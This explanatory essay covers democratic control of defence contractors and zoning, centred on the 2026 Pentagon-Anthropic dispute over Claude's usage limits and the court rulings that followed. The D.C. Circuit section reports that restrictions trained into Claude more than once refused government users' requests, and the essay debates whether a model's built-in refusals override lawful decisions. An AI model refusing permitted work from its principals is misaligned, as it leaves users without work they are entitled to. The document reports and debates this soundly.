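A contractor that makes anything on the United States Munitions List must register with the State Department, even if it never exports. To sell such an item abroad, it usually needs a licence that names the buyer and the intended use, and the buyer must promise not to pass it on without permission. Many large sales go through the Pentagon instead, which buys from the contractor and sells to the foreign government. The controls also cover technical drawings and know-how. In 2024 RTX, Raytheon's parent company, agreed to a $200 million penalty over 750 alleged violations, many of them involving technical data.

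The president has to notify Congress before the largest arms sales to other countries. In early 2025, the threshold for most countries was $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for weapons or services generally, and Congress had 30 days to respond. For NATO members and a few other close allies, the thresholds were $25 million and $100 million, and Congress had 15 days. An April 2025 executive order directed officials to work with Congress on raising these thresholds.

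The Pentagon can't buy a weapon unless Congress votes for the money, but a foreign sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents realistically need two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Majorities in both houses voted to stop the sales, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the sales went ahead. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Its influence comes earlier, because the State Department normally shows large sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees first and often waits if one of them objects.

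Another law, the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the Pentagon place "rated" orders, which a company must accept and fill before its ordinary customers' orders. The Pentagon places about 300,000 of them a year, mostly for routine supplies. A company can refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply, so the power is more useful for getting existing products sooner than for making companies invent new ones. Congress gave most of the Act an expiry date and has renewed it dozens of times.

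### What the companies still decide

Contractors remain private in most ways that matter to their owners. Shareholders own them, boards choose and pay the managers, and a company can decline to bid on a weapon contract it thinks will lose money. The government limits how much of each executive's pay a contractor may charge to its contracts (less than $700,000 in 2025), but the company can pay more out of its profits.

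The January 2026 order on contractors' share buybacks and pay moves this boundary. It uses the government's position as a customer, without nationalising anything or setting a general rule for companies. It tells the Pentagon to write the restrictions into future contracts and to give a company it considers underperforming 15 days to propose a remedy. A contractor could avoid the new clauses by refusing new work, but this is hardly practical for a company that sells mostly to the Pentagon. The same month, the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the missile business of the contractor L3Harris, an exception to the private ownership of contractors.

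The Pentagon can also refuse to deal with a company, as it moved to do with Anthropic in 2026. This power is strongest against a business with no other customers, so it gives the Pentagon more control over a missile maker, which has few, than over an AI company, which may have millions.

### Late, over budget and hard to audit

The results are poor. GAO's July 2026 assessment covered 104 of the most expensive weapon programmes, which the department expects to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 had risen in cost since the previous year, by a total of $122 billion, while 16 had fallen, by a total of $47 billion. Major programmes that hadn't yet delivered were expected to take more than 12 years on average from start to first usable weapon. That average excludes six programmes that were so late they had no new date.

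Some defence programmes fail to deliver what was planned. The Navy cut its Constellation frigates from 20 ships to two after years of design problems. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle programme after more than seven years of development. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites that had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion.

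Large private projects also run late, so these figures don't prove that public control is to blame. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) traces some of the waste to the budget process, in which the department secures long-term money before it knows what the forces will need. Successful companies adjust a product's goals as they learn what customers want. A legislature has a good reason to ask what it is buying before it pays, but the answer then becomes a fixed requirement, and engineers spend years meeting it even if the threat or the technology has changed. To that extent the control itself causes the waste, and a legislature that had to approve software in advance would face the same problem.

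The department's accounts are another weak point. It has failed all nine department-wide financial audits since the first in 2018, most recently in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11, and those 14 hold 56% of its assets. The department runs 149 financial systems, some on 50-year-old code. Congress has given it until fiscal 2028 to pass an audit. A failed audit means the department can't show that its books are right, which makes it harder for Congress to judge its next budget request. It doesn't necessarily mean that money was stolen.

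### Five companies and a revolving door

The Defense Department can bargain hard with a contractor only if it can buy from another. In 2022 the department reported that mergers since the 1990s had reduced its leading aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three. The government encouraged the mergers. At a dinner in 1993, later nicknamed the Last Supper, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry leaders that shrinking budgets wouldn't support all of them. The count of five leaves out newer suppliers such as SpaceX and Anduril, but they don't build submarines or intercontinental missiles.

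Contractors' freedom not to bid can leave the government with only one company to choose from. In 2019, Boeing dropped out of the competition to develop the Air Force's Sentinel missile, complaining that Northrop Grumman had an unfair advantage after buying one of the two main American makers of large solid rocket motors. Northrop then won a $13.3 billion development contract as the only bidder.

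Overcharging can be worse for small parts than for missiles. TransDigm buys companies that are the only makers of particular aircraft parts. In 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined 47 of these parts. It treated profit of up to 15% over cost as reasonable and found that TransDigm had earned excess profit on 46 of them, with margins from 17% to 4,451%. The contracting officers had broadly followed the rules. Most of the contracts were too small to require TransDigm to certify its costs, and the company usually refused when officers asked for the data anyway. TransDigm denied wrongdoing but repaid $16.1 million. In 2021 a second review covered a larger group of parts and found at least $20.8 million more in excess profit.

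These cases show what happens when a sole supplier can keep its costs secret, but the sums are tiny beside the defence budget and the watchdog chose its samples, so they don't show what contractors earn in general. From 1951 to 1979 a federal Renegotiation Board could recover excessive profits, but in the TransDigm cases the Inspector General could only recommend that officials ask for a voluntary refund. Britain still sets a baseline profit rate each year for larger defence contracts that it awards without competition. The United States has just quadrupled the threshold above which contractors must certify their costs.

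People also move between the defence department and its contractors. A 2021 GAO report found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 of the department's former senior or acquisition officials in 2019. Contractors gain people who understand what soldiers need, and many of these former officials must by law wait before lobbying their old colleagues. But an official who hopes for a job with a company has a reason not to quarrel with it. This can lead to capture without bribery, though the number of moves doesn't show how often that happens.

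Members of Congress have their own interest in factories back home. In 2012 the Army's chief of staff, Raymond Odierno, told lawmakers that the Army didn't need more Abrams tanks for the time being. Congress paid for them anyway, partly to keep a plant in Ohio open. In its 2026 request, the department proposed less money for the Air Force's E-7A radar plane (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but Congress put money back and development continued.

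Such cases are still democratic control, since elected representatives are overruling generals. The representatives may also be right, because the services neglect some weapons for reasons of their own and a closed factory is hard to reopen in a war. The tanks are a better example of capture than the radar plane, because the main argument for them was about the plant. The risk of capture grows as contractors spread work across more states. Lockheed Martin advertises suppliers for its F-35 fighter in almost every state, which gives most senators a reason to protect it whatever it costs.

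### Would lighter oversight work better?

Many people in both parties think the Pentagon's rules drive good suppliers away. A company new to Pentagon work may need a new accounting system before it can bid for a large contract, and it has to show the department what its products cost to make. GovCIO Media & Research's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* says this overhead often deters agile technology firms. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025) praised the 2026 act for cutting the complexity, cost and risk of doing business with the department. If they are right, rules meant to keep prices down may raise them by leaving fewer rivals to the big contractors that can afford to comply.

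The number of small businesses with defence contracts fell by about 40% between 2011 and 2020, according to GAO. But the Defense Department also bundled many small purchases into fewer, larger contracts in those years, so the rules are only part of the reason.

The faster route has a less encouraging record. Skipping paperwork did little for programmes whose engineering wasn't sound. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO tracked on this route started with immature technology, and many struggled to deliver anything usable. The Army's augmented-reality headset, built by Microsoft, took seven years. Soldiers found it uncomfortable and no better than the equipment they already had, and almost 10,000 headsets are now in storage. The same route helped the F-15EX fighter, which used technology that already worked, move to full production within five years.

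When the government decides where it can safely relax cost checks, competition seems a better guide than a company's history with the Pentagon. If three companies offer similar drones, the Pentagon can compare their prices and has little need to know what each drone costs to build. But cost data may be the public's only protection when a single company makes a part. The 2026 exemption depends on whether a company is new to defence work, so a new supplier could keep its costs private even after becoming the only supplier.

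### Firmer control over use than over price

The public, through its government, has much firmer control over who uses American weapons than over what they cost or whether they are needed. Soldiers fire a missile on orders from the president, and the company that made it has no say. Presidents and Congress have disagreed for decades over who may start a war, but contractors aren't part of that dispute. Companies also need a government licence before they can export weapons. Congress must approve spending on a weapon in advance too, but to judge its price and whether it is needed, Congress relies heavily on estimates from the services that want it and the companies that hope to build it.

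Overseers' access to information varies in the same way, though less neatly. The State Department learns from a licence application who wants a weapon and what for, but officials know less about what happens after delivery. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon and the State Department hadn't fully investigated whether Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had used American equipment in strikes that harmed civilians in Yemen. On costs, GAO's assessment leaves out classified programmes, which make up a substantial part of the services' spending, and relies partly on programme reports from December 2023, because the Pentagon issued no full set for the following year. The Pentagon published no report of its Sentinel review, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, and GAO's study of the programme's cost overrun is restricted. Some of this secrecy protects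 real military secrets, but it also hides mistakes from voters.

Officials can refuse an export licence before any harm occurs. Congress can in principle stop a weapon in any year by not paying for it, but this gets harder over time. By the time the Sentinel's true cost became known, the Minuteman was so old that the department saw little or no margin before it needed replacing. LaPlante had to choose between an expensive missile and a possible gap in the nuclear force.

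The right to contest a decision belongs mostly to people inside the system. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, and an employee who reports fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Outsiders have fewer options. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after a crash at sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company had warned the government of any dangers known to the company but not to the government. Public control of the design can therefore protect the company from lawsuits by people the design harms. Ranchers near the planned Sentinel silos can comment on the environmental review, which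 covers the silos' location and their effect on the land, but ranchers who oppose buying the missile at all have to appeal to their members of Congress.

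## May a supplier limit what an elected government does with its product?

A company that makes missiles for the Pentagon has no say in which targets the Pentagon chooses. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with an AI model, Claude, on terms that ruled out two uses, and in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make it drop them. Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but he wouldn't supply Claude for uses that he thought were unsafe or that the law didn't yet adequately cover.

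### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

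The terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Under this kind of term, often called an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier can't limit what the government does with a product as long as the law allows it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

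Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to fire weapons by itself. The maker is well placed to form that engineering judgement, though a better model might change it. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". This is a judgement about what the law should be, and a software company has no special claim to make it.

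Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted to do neither of these things, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides were arguing about who would decide in future, and no planned operation depended on the outcome.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from defence systems on national security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since excluding Claude as a danger is inconsistent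 with forcing Anthropic to supply it because it is indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

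### Two statutes, two courts

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. One law, from 2010, covers national security systems, and challenges under it begin in an ordinary federal trial court. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The laws also define supply chain risk differently. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials have more typically applied the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments.

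In California, Judge Lin blocked the February and March orders on 26 March while the case continued. She left the department free to stop using Claude by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Judge Lin found the department's evidence thin. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it, and the department dropped that argument. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, although the department tests each new model before use and decides when to install it. Michael had also written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

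She concluded from this that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also held that the 2010 law is about covert sabotage, so it doesn't cover a supplier that openly states which terms it will accept, however stubborn that supplier is.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government.

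Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk the law covers. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation then under way had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The judges held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards satisfied due process.

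Judge Lin had examined what appear to be some of the same incidents and treated them as much less serious. In her account, Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, because staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software company, questioned the use of Claude. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Her more detailed account makes the risk look small. But the majority asked only whether the department had adequate grounds for worry, an easier standard for the government to meet.

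The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion hurt the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had awarded it a large contract anyway. Officials excluded the company only when it rejected the clause. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide the free speech question. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

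The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were reviewing different orders:

| Order | What it did | What the court decided |
|--|--|--|
| Trump's post of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Lin ruled that it was retaliation and that agencies couldn't carry it out. |
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence | The department conceded that no statute allowed this, and Judge Lin ruled it unlawful. |
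| Designation under the 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful. |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Kept Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1. |

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, but contractors can still use Claude in their work for other customers.

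On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for taking key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's evidence is suggestive but limited to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

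### Why leave it to elected leaders?

The argument against Anthropic predates the dispute. When the data-analysis company Palantir filed to list its shares in 2020, its chief executive, Alex Karp, opened the filing with a letter about Silicon Valley. He wrote that its engineers may know more than most people about building software, but not about "how society should be organized or what justice requires". He criticised companies that turned down military work on moral grounds while making their money from advertising. Karp did think a company could choose its customers, since the same filing ruled out selling to the Chinese Communist Party. But he objected to engineers settling questions for their own country that its citizens ought to settle.

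Luckey made a more practical version of the argument during the dispute, when he asked people on X to imagine a missile company whose contract forbade the use of its missiles against innocent civilians. Even with a rule that nearly everyone would approve of, somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian, who is innocent, and whether a person who dies near the target was a target too. If the company decides, it needs secret intelligence, and it can use its position to demand more of it. Anthropic's limits raise similar questions, such as whether "mass" surveillance begins at a thousand people or a million, and whether a weapon counts as autonomous if an officer chose the area where it searches for targets.

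Michael described something close to what Luckey feared. In a court declaration, he said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin saw this as an offer to be flexible, but a commander with a missile approaching might see it differently. Michael's account is the best evidence that the limits could have given Anthropic a role in operations.

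Altman's company, OpenAI, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman soon said on X that he believed in the democratic process and was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. He said a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance would terrify him too, and he opposed the designation of Anthropic. OpenAI says its contract allows all lawful purposes and refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and weapons. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. So the Pentagon accepted some written limits, at least from a supplier that tied them to the law instead of its own judgement. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

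The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, concedes the most to Anthropic and is more persuasive for it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes, "A company may criticize the government and decline its business." He also agrees with Judge Lin that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he thinks a supplier of essential AI can't take the business and keep control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be certain what it has bought.

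The government is also easier to hold accountable. If Hegseth misuses an AI system, Congress can question him and cut his budget, and voters can replace the president who appointed him. Nobody outside Anthropic can do anything similar to Amodei. A modern army also buys from thousands of companies. If the makers of its maps, engines and satellites each wrote their own rules of war, officers would have to check all of them before acting. People who were alarmed that Musk could decide where Ukraine's army had internet service have some reason to be alarmed by Anthropic's limits too, although Anthropic announced them beforehand and could not switch the system off.

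### The right to say no

Anthropic's defenders reply that it was only setting terms for its product, which the government could accept or buy elsewhere. Federal buying rules generally let agencies accept a software maker's usual licence if it complies with the law and meets their needs. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said there were plenty. Even if switching takes months, one vendor among several has much less power over the army than a company with a monopoly on something it can't do without.

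Hegseth's word "veto" also overstates the power the contract gave Anthropic. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic could have protested, declined to supply the next model or gone to court. American courts usually award contractors money in such cases rather than order the military to stop. The department could therefore have used Claude in an emergency and argued about it later. Restrictions trained into the model are a more serious concern, because a legal argument can't make the model comply when it refuses an order. But the department can test a model for such refusals and reject the model if it finds them.

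This reply justifies a supplier in refusing a contract, and it equally justifies the department in refusing to buy from Anthropic. Judge Lin agreed that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, but she objected to its punishing Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders, and the company estimated that the orders could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The D.C. Circuit partly answered her objection by pointing out that cancelling a contract doesn't keep Claude out of the products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. That is a reason for the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law, but not for barring a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

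The briefs from outside groups focused on this difference. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while Thayer filed the only brief for the government that the opinion lists. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that the government was attaching conditions to matters outside the contract, which would unsettle markets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had also backed Anthropic, warned after the ruling that it widens what counts as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Contractors have an obvious interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over them, but the former officers used to depend on suppliers, so their support is harder to discount.

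Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, were skeptical of both sides' virtue in an essay that March. They argued that the leading AI models perform similarly, so a reputation for ethics helps Anthropic sell its models. They said Congress should restrict any military use of AI that the public finds unacceptable, and strengthen the protections in procurement law if people dislike how the government bullied a supplier.

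A supplier's conscience is weak protection for the public. Anthropic had already bargained away most of its restrictions in private, and it could have dropped the last two without asking anyone. When it refused, a competitor signed within hours. Amodei seemed to accept some of this. He told CBS News after the split that Congress should ultimately decide these questions, but that it moves slowly and the companies see what the technology can do first. This makes the limits a stopgap, but doesn't give them any democratic authority.

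### What happens when Congress is silent

An "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the legislature only where Congress has passed a clear law. Without one, almost any use is lawful, and the executive decides both what to do and, initially, whether it is legal.

No statute clearly matched either of Anthropic's limits. Federal agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand similar records from a phone company. AI makes such data far more useful because it can combine records into profiles of millions of people at a lower cost than any team of analysts could. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to restrict these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The main rule on weapons is a Pentagon directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. It requires "appropriate levels of human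 judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

When the legislature has set no rule, either an elected president's appointee or an unelected company decides. The Supreme Court has long refused to treat a president's election as sufficient authority for whatever he orders, so the choice is harder than Luckey would say.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was about to begin, and Truman said it would endanger the supply of weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he couldn't do this, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to end strikes and decided against it.

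Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had the most influence since. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his actions and least when he defies what Congress wants. If Congress has said nothing, the president is in a "zone of twilight" in which he may or may not have the power, depending on events. Jackson's test is based on what Congress has done, so under it Truman gained no extra power from being elected when the steel companies' managers weren't.

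Anthropic's lawyers cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to drop the company's products, but Judge Lin rejected this claim. She wrote that they had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing and hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional power to give the order. This seems reasonable, since telling his own agencies what software to use is a much more ordinary act for a president than seizing a steel mill.

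The principle still helps in judging whether the orders were democratic control, which depends on the legislature granting the power and the courts reviewing its use. Declining to renew Anthropic's contract would easily have met this standard, since Congress pays for the department's software and lets the department choose the supplier. Hegseth claimed to speak for the people when he banned contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the ban fails the standard because his own lawyers could find no statute that gave him this power.

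The exclusion under the 2018 law is harder to judge. Congress passed the law, can amend it, and provided for judges to review each decision. If the majority has read the law correctly, the exclusion is a form of democratic control, even if an unwise one. But a law that lets a secretary exclude any supplier he can't fully trust gives him very little direction. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the designation lacks an "intelligible principle", the guidance Congress must give when it delegates power. And if Henderson is right that Congress never authorised this use, the department has turned a law on supply chain security into a way of winning contract disputes, without any legislator voting for that.

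The threat that Hegseth dropped, an order under the Defense Production Act, had a stronger democratic basis, because Congress keeps renewing that law. Anthropic might still have defeated such an order by arguing that it didn't normally supply a Claude without limits. But a court would then have decided the question that matters here, whether Congress lets the government compel such a sale.

In a second case, the Supreme Court considered whether officials may punish a critic through its business partners. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped serving gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), all nine justices held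 that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like, but they may not use their power over other companies to suppress its views.

Hegseth's ban resembles what the NRA alleged, except that he announced it in public. The government's lawyers argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no speech. Judge Lin responded by citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials can escape the First Amendment by targeting a group's business relationships. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that Anthropic's refusal, not its criticism, had caused the exclusion. Both courts may be partly right. The refusal probably ended the negotiations, since nothing had happened to Anthropic during years of advocacy. But it doesn't explain as well why the penalty went so far beyond the contract, or why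 Michael dwelt on the company's statements to the press in his memo.

Protecting Anthropic's freedom of speech also benefits the public. People know much of what they do about the Pentagon's demands because the two sides argued in the open. Voters can't ask Congress to restrict a use of AI that they have never heard of. A supplier that expects to lose its other customers if it speaks up will quietly sign or leave, and the legislature will learn less about what the executive is buying.

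### Did supporters of government control change sides?

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs both AI and defence companies, mocked Anthropic's supporters on X, joking that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. The joke seems to fit Amodei, who asked for regulation for years and then refused to let an elected government decide how to use his product.

The charge of hypocrisy depends on treating all government control as the same thing. Amodei had asked for laws that would bind every AI company, including his own, after a public debate and a vote. Hegseth wanted one company to accept a contract term by Friday afternoon. A builder can support strict fire codes and still object, without hypocrisy, when the mayor takes away her licence because she refused to put up a building she thought unsafe.

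The joke was fair to some people. Those who had argued that AI was too dangerous to leave in private hands, and then cheered a chief executive for overruling the Pentagon, at least needed to explain how those views were consistent. So did those who had opposed AI safety laws as government overreach and then defended an order telling private companies whom they could do business with.

Asking people what they would accept from Congress is an easy way to tell whether they are defending a principle or a side. Someone who believes that elected leaders should decide ought to accept a statute that bans the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, even if the president objects. Someone who sided with Anthropic ought to accept a statute that makes "any lawful use" a condition of every military AI contract. Anthropic could still decline to bid, as Boeing did on the Sentinel, and the Pentagon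 would have to buy from another company.

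## How do voters control what gets built, and with what results?

The Pentagon buys from its contractors, whereas a town usually buys nothing from the people who build its houses and shops. The town can still decide, before construction starts, what landowners may build on their own land. Like those builders, most software companies sell mainly to private customers, so zoning is the closer comparison in this respect.

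### A power on loan from the state

In most states, towns can zone only because the state lets them. States hold the "police power", the general authority to make laws for health, safety, morals and welfare, and delegate part of it to local governments through an enabling act. Many states copied a model act that a committee under Herbert Hoover, then the commerce secretary, first circulated in 1922. According to the Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), 48 cities and towns had zoning in September 1921, and at least 425 had it by January 1926. Nineteen states had used some or all of the model by 1925.

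The model lets an elected council divide its municipality into districts and set the height, size, density and use of buildings in each. The rules must be the same for each kind of building throughout a district, so the council can't favour one owner over another. They must also follow a comprehensive plan, and the council must hold a public hearing, with at least 15 days' notice, before any rule takes effect.

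A board of adjustment deals with individual cases. CALI's *The Zoning System* explains that the board hears appeals against officials' decisions and rules on special exceptions, which are uses the ordinance allows only after a case-by-case check. The board can also grant a variance, which excuses a plot from a rule that would cause its owner unnecessary hardship. North Carolina's current statute still keeps much of the state's 1923 act, including the uniform rules within districts, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *The 100th Anniversary of the North Carolina Zoning Enabling Act*.

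The zoning rules gave neighbours extra weight. If the owners of a fifth of the land beside a proposed change signed a protest, the change needed the votes of three-quarters of the council, so a proposal for apartments could fail even if a majority of members supported it.

### The village and the factory land

Euclid, a village on the edge of Cleveland, adopted zoning in 1922. Ambler Realty owned vacant land there that it hoped to sell for factories. The company said zoning had cut the land's value by three-quarters, from about $10,000 an acre for industry to no more than $2,500 for housing, and that the village had paid it nothing for the loss.

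In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Company* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld the village's zoning ordinance. The justices compared zoning to traffic rules, which had also seemed unnecessary until cities became crowded. They also drew on nuisance law, under which a harmless activity can be wrong in a particular place, "like a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard". If the reasons for a zoning line are "fairly debatable", the council's judgement prevails. An owner who challenges a line has to show that it is arbitrary, which is hard, though in 1928 an owner in Cambridge, Massachusetts, won such a case about a single plot.

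Ambler's lawyer, Newton Baker, a former mayor of Cleveland, called the village's limits "accidental political lines". He argued, as critics of zoning still do, that if Euclid could turn industry away, so could every other suburb, and the region would run short of good sites. The justices replied that Euclid was a separate municipality and that its council presumably spoke for most of its inhabitants. But they allowed that in some cases the interest of the general public might so far outweigh a town's that the town couldn't stand in the way.

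The Supreme Court justices were less generous about apartments, writing that in a district of detached houses an apartment block was often "a mere parasite" that exploited the open space around it. The trial judge, who had ruled for Ambler, thought the ordinance would sort people by income, but the justices didn't address this.

### Permits by rule and permits by hearing

A zoning ordinance consists of a map and a code. Suppose a landowner's plot is in a district the map labels R-2. The code for R-2 allows two homes on a plot, up to 35 feet high and at least 20 feet from the street, with one parking space each. If her drawings meet those limits and the building code, an official has to give her a permit, even if the neighbours dislike the design. Planners call this building "by right".

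If she wants to build three homes, she has to ask for a variance or a change to the zoning map. Her request then goes through discretionary review, in which a board or council decides her case individually, usually after a public hearing. It can refuse, or tell her to submit a new plan with fewer homes and more parking.

Voters have some control over what gets built under both by-right permitting and discretionary review, but at different stages. When projects that meet the zoning code are permitted by right, voters have their say when the council writes the code. Under discretionary review, whoever turns up can argue about each building again. A strict code pushes more projects into discretionary review because fewer of them fit the rules.

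*How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) describes the planning review in Los Angeles, which is required for every project of 50 or more homes and any project that requests a variance. About three-quarters of projects with 20 to 49 homes also go through it, because so many need variances. Opponents can appeal the planners' decision to one of seven area commissions, whose political appointees hold public hearings. The project goes on to a purely technical check only after this process is finished.

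Large apartment projects that needed discretionary permits spent a median of 7.5 months in permitting in Boston, 13 in Los Angeles, 30 in New York and 33 in San Francisco, according to White House Council of Economic Advisers figures quoted by Claremont McKenna College.

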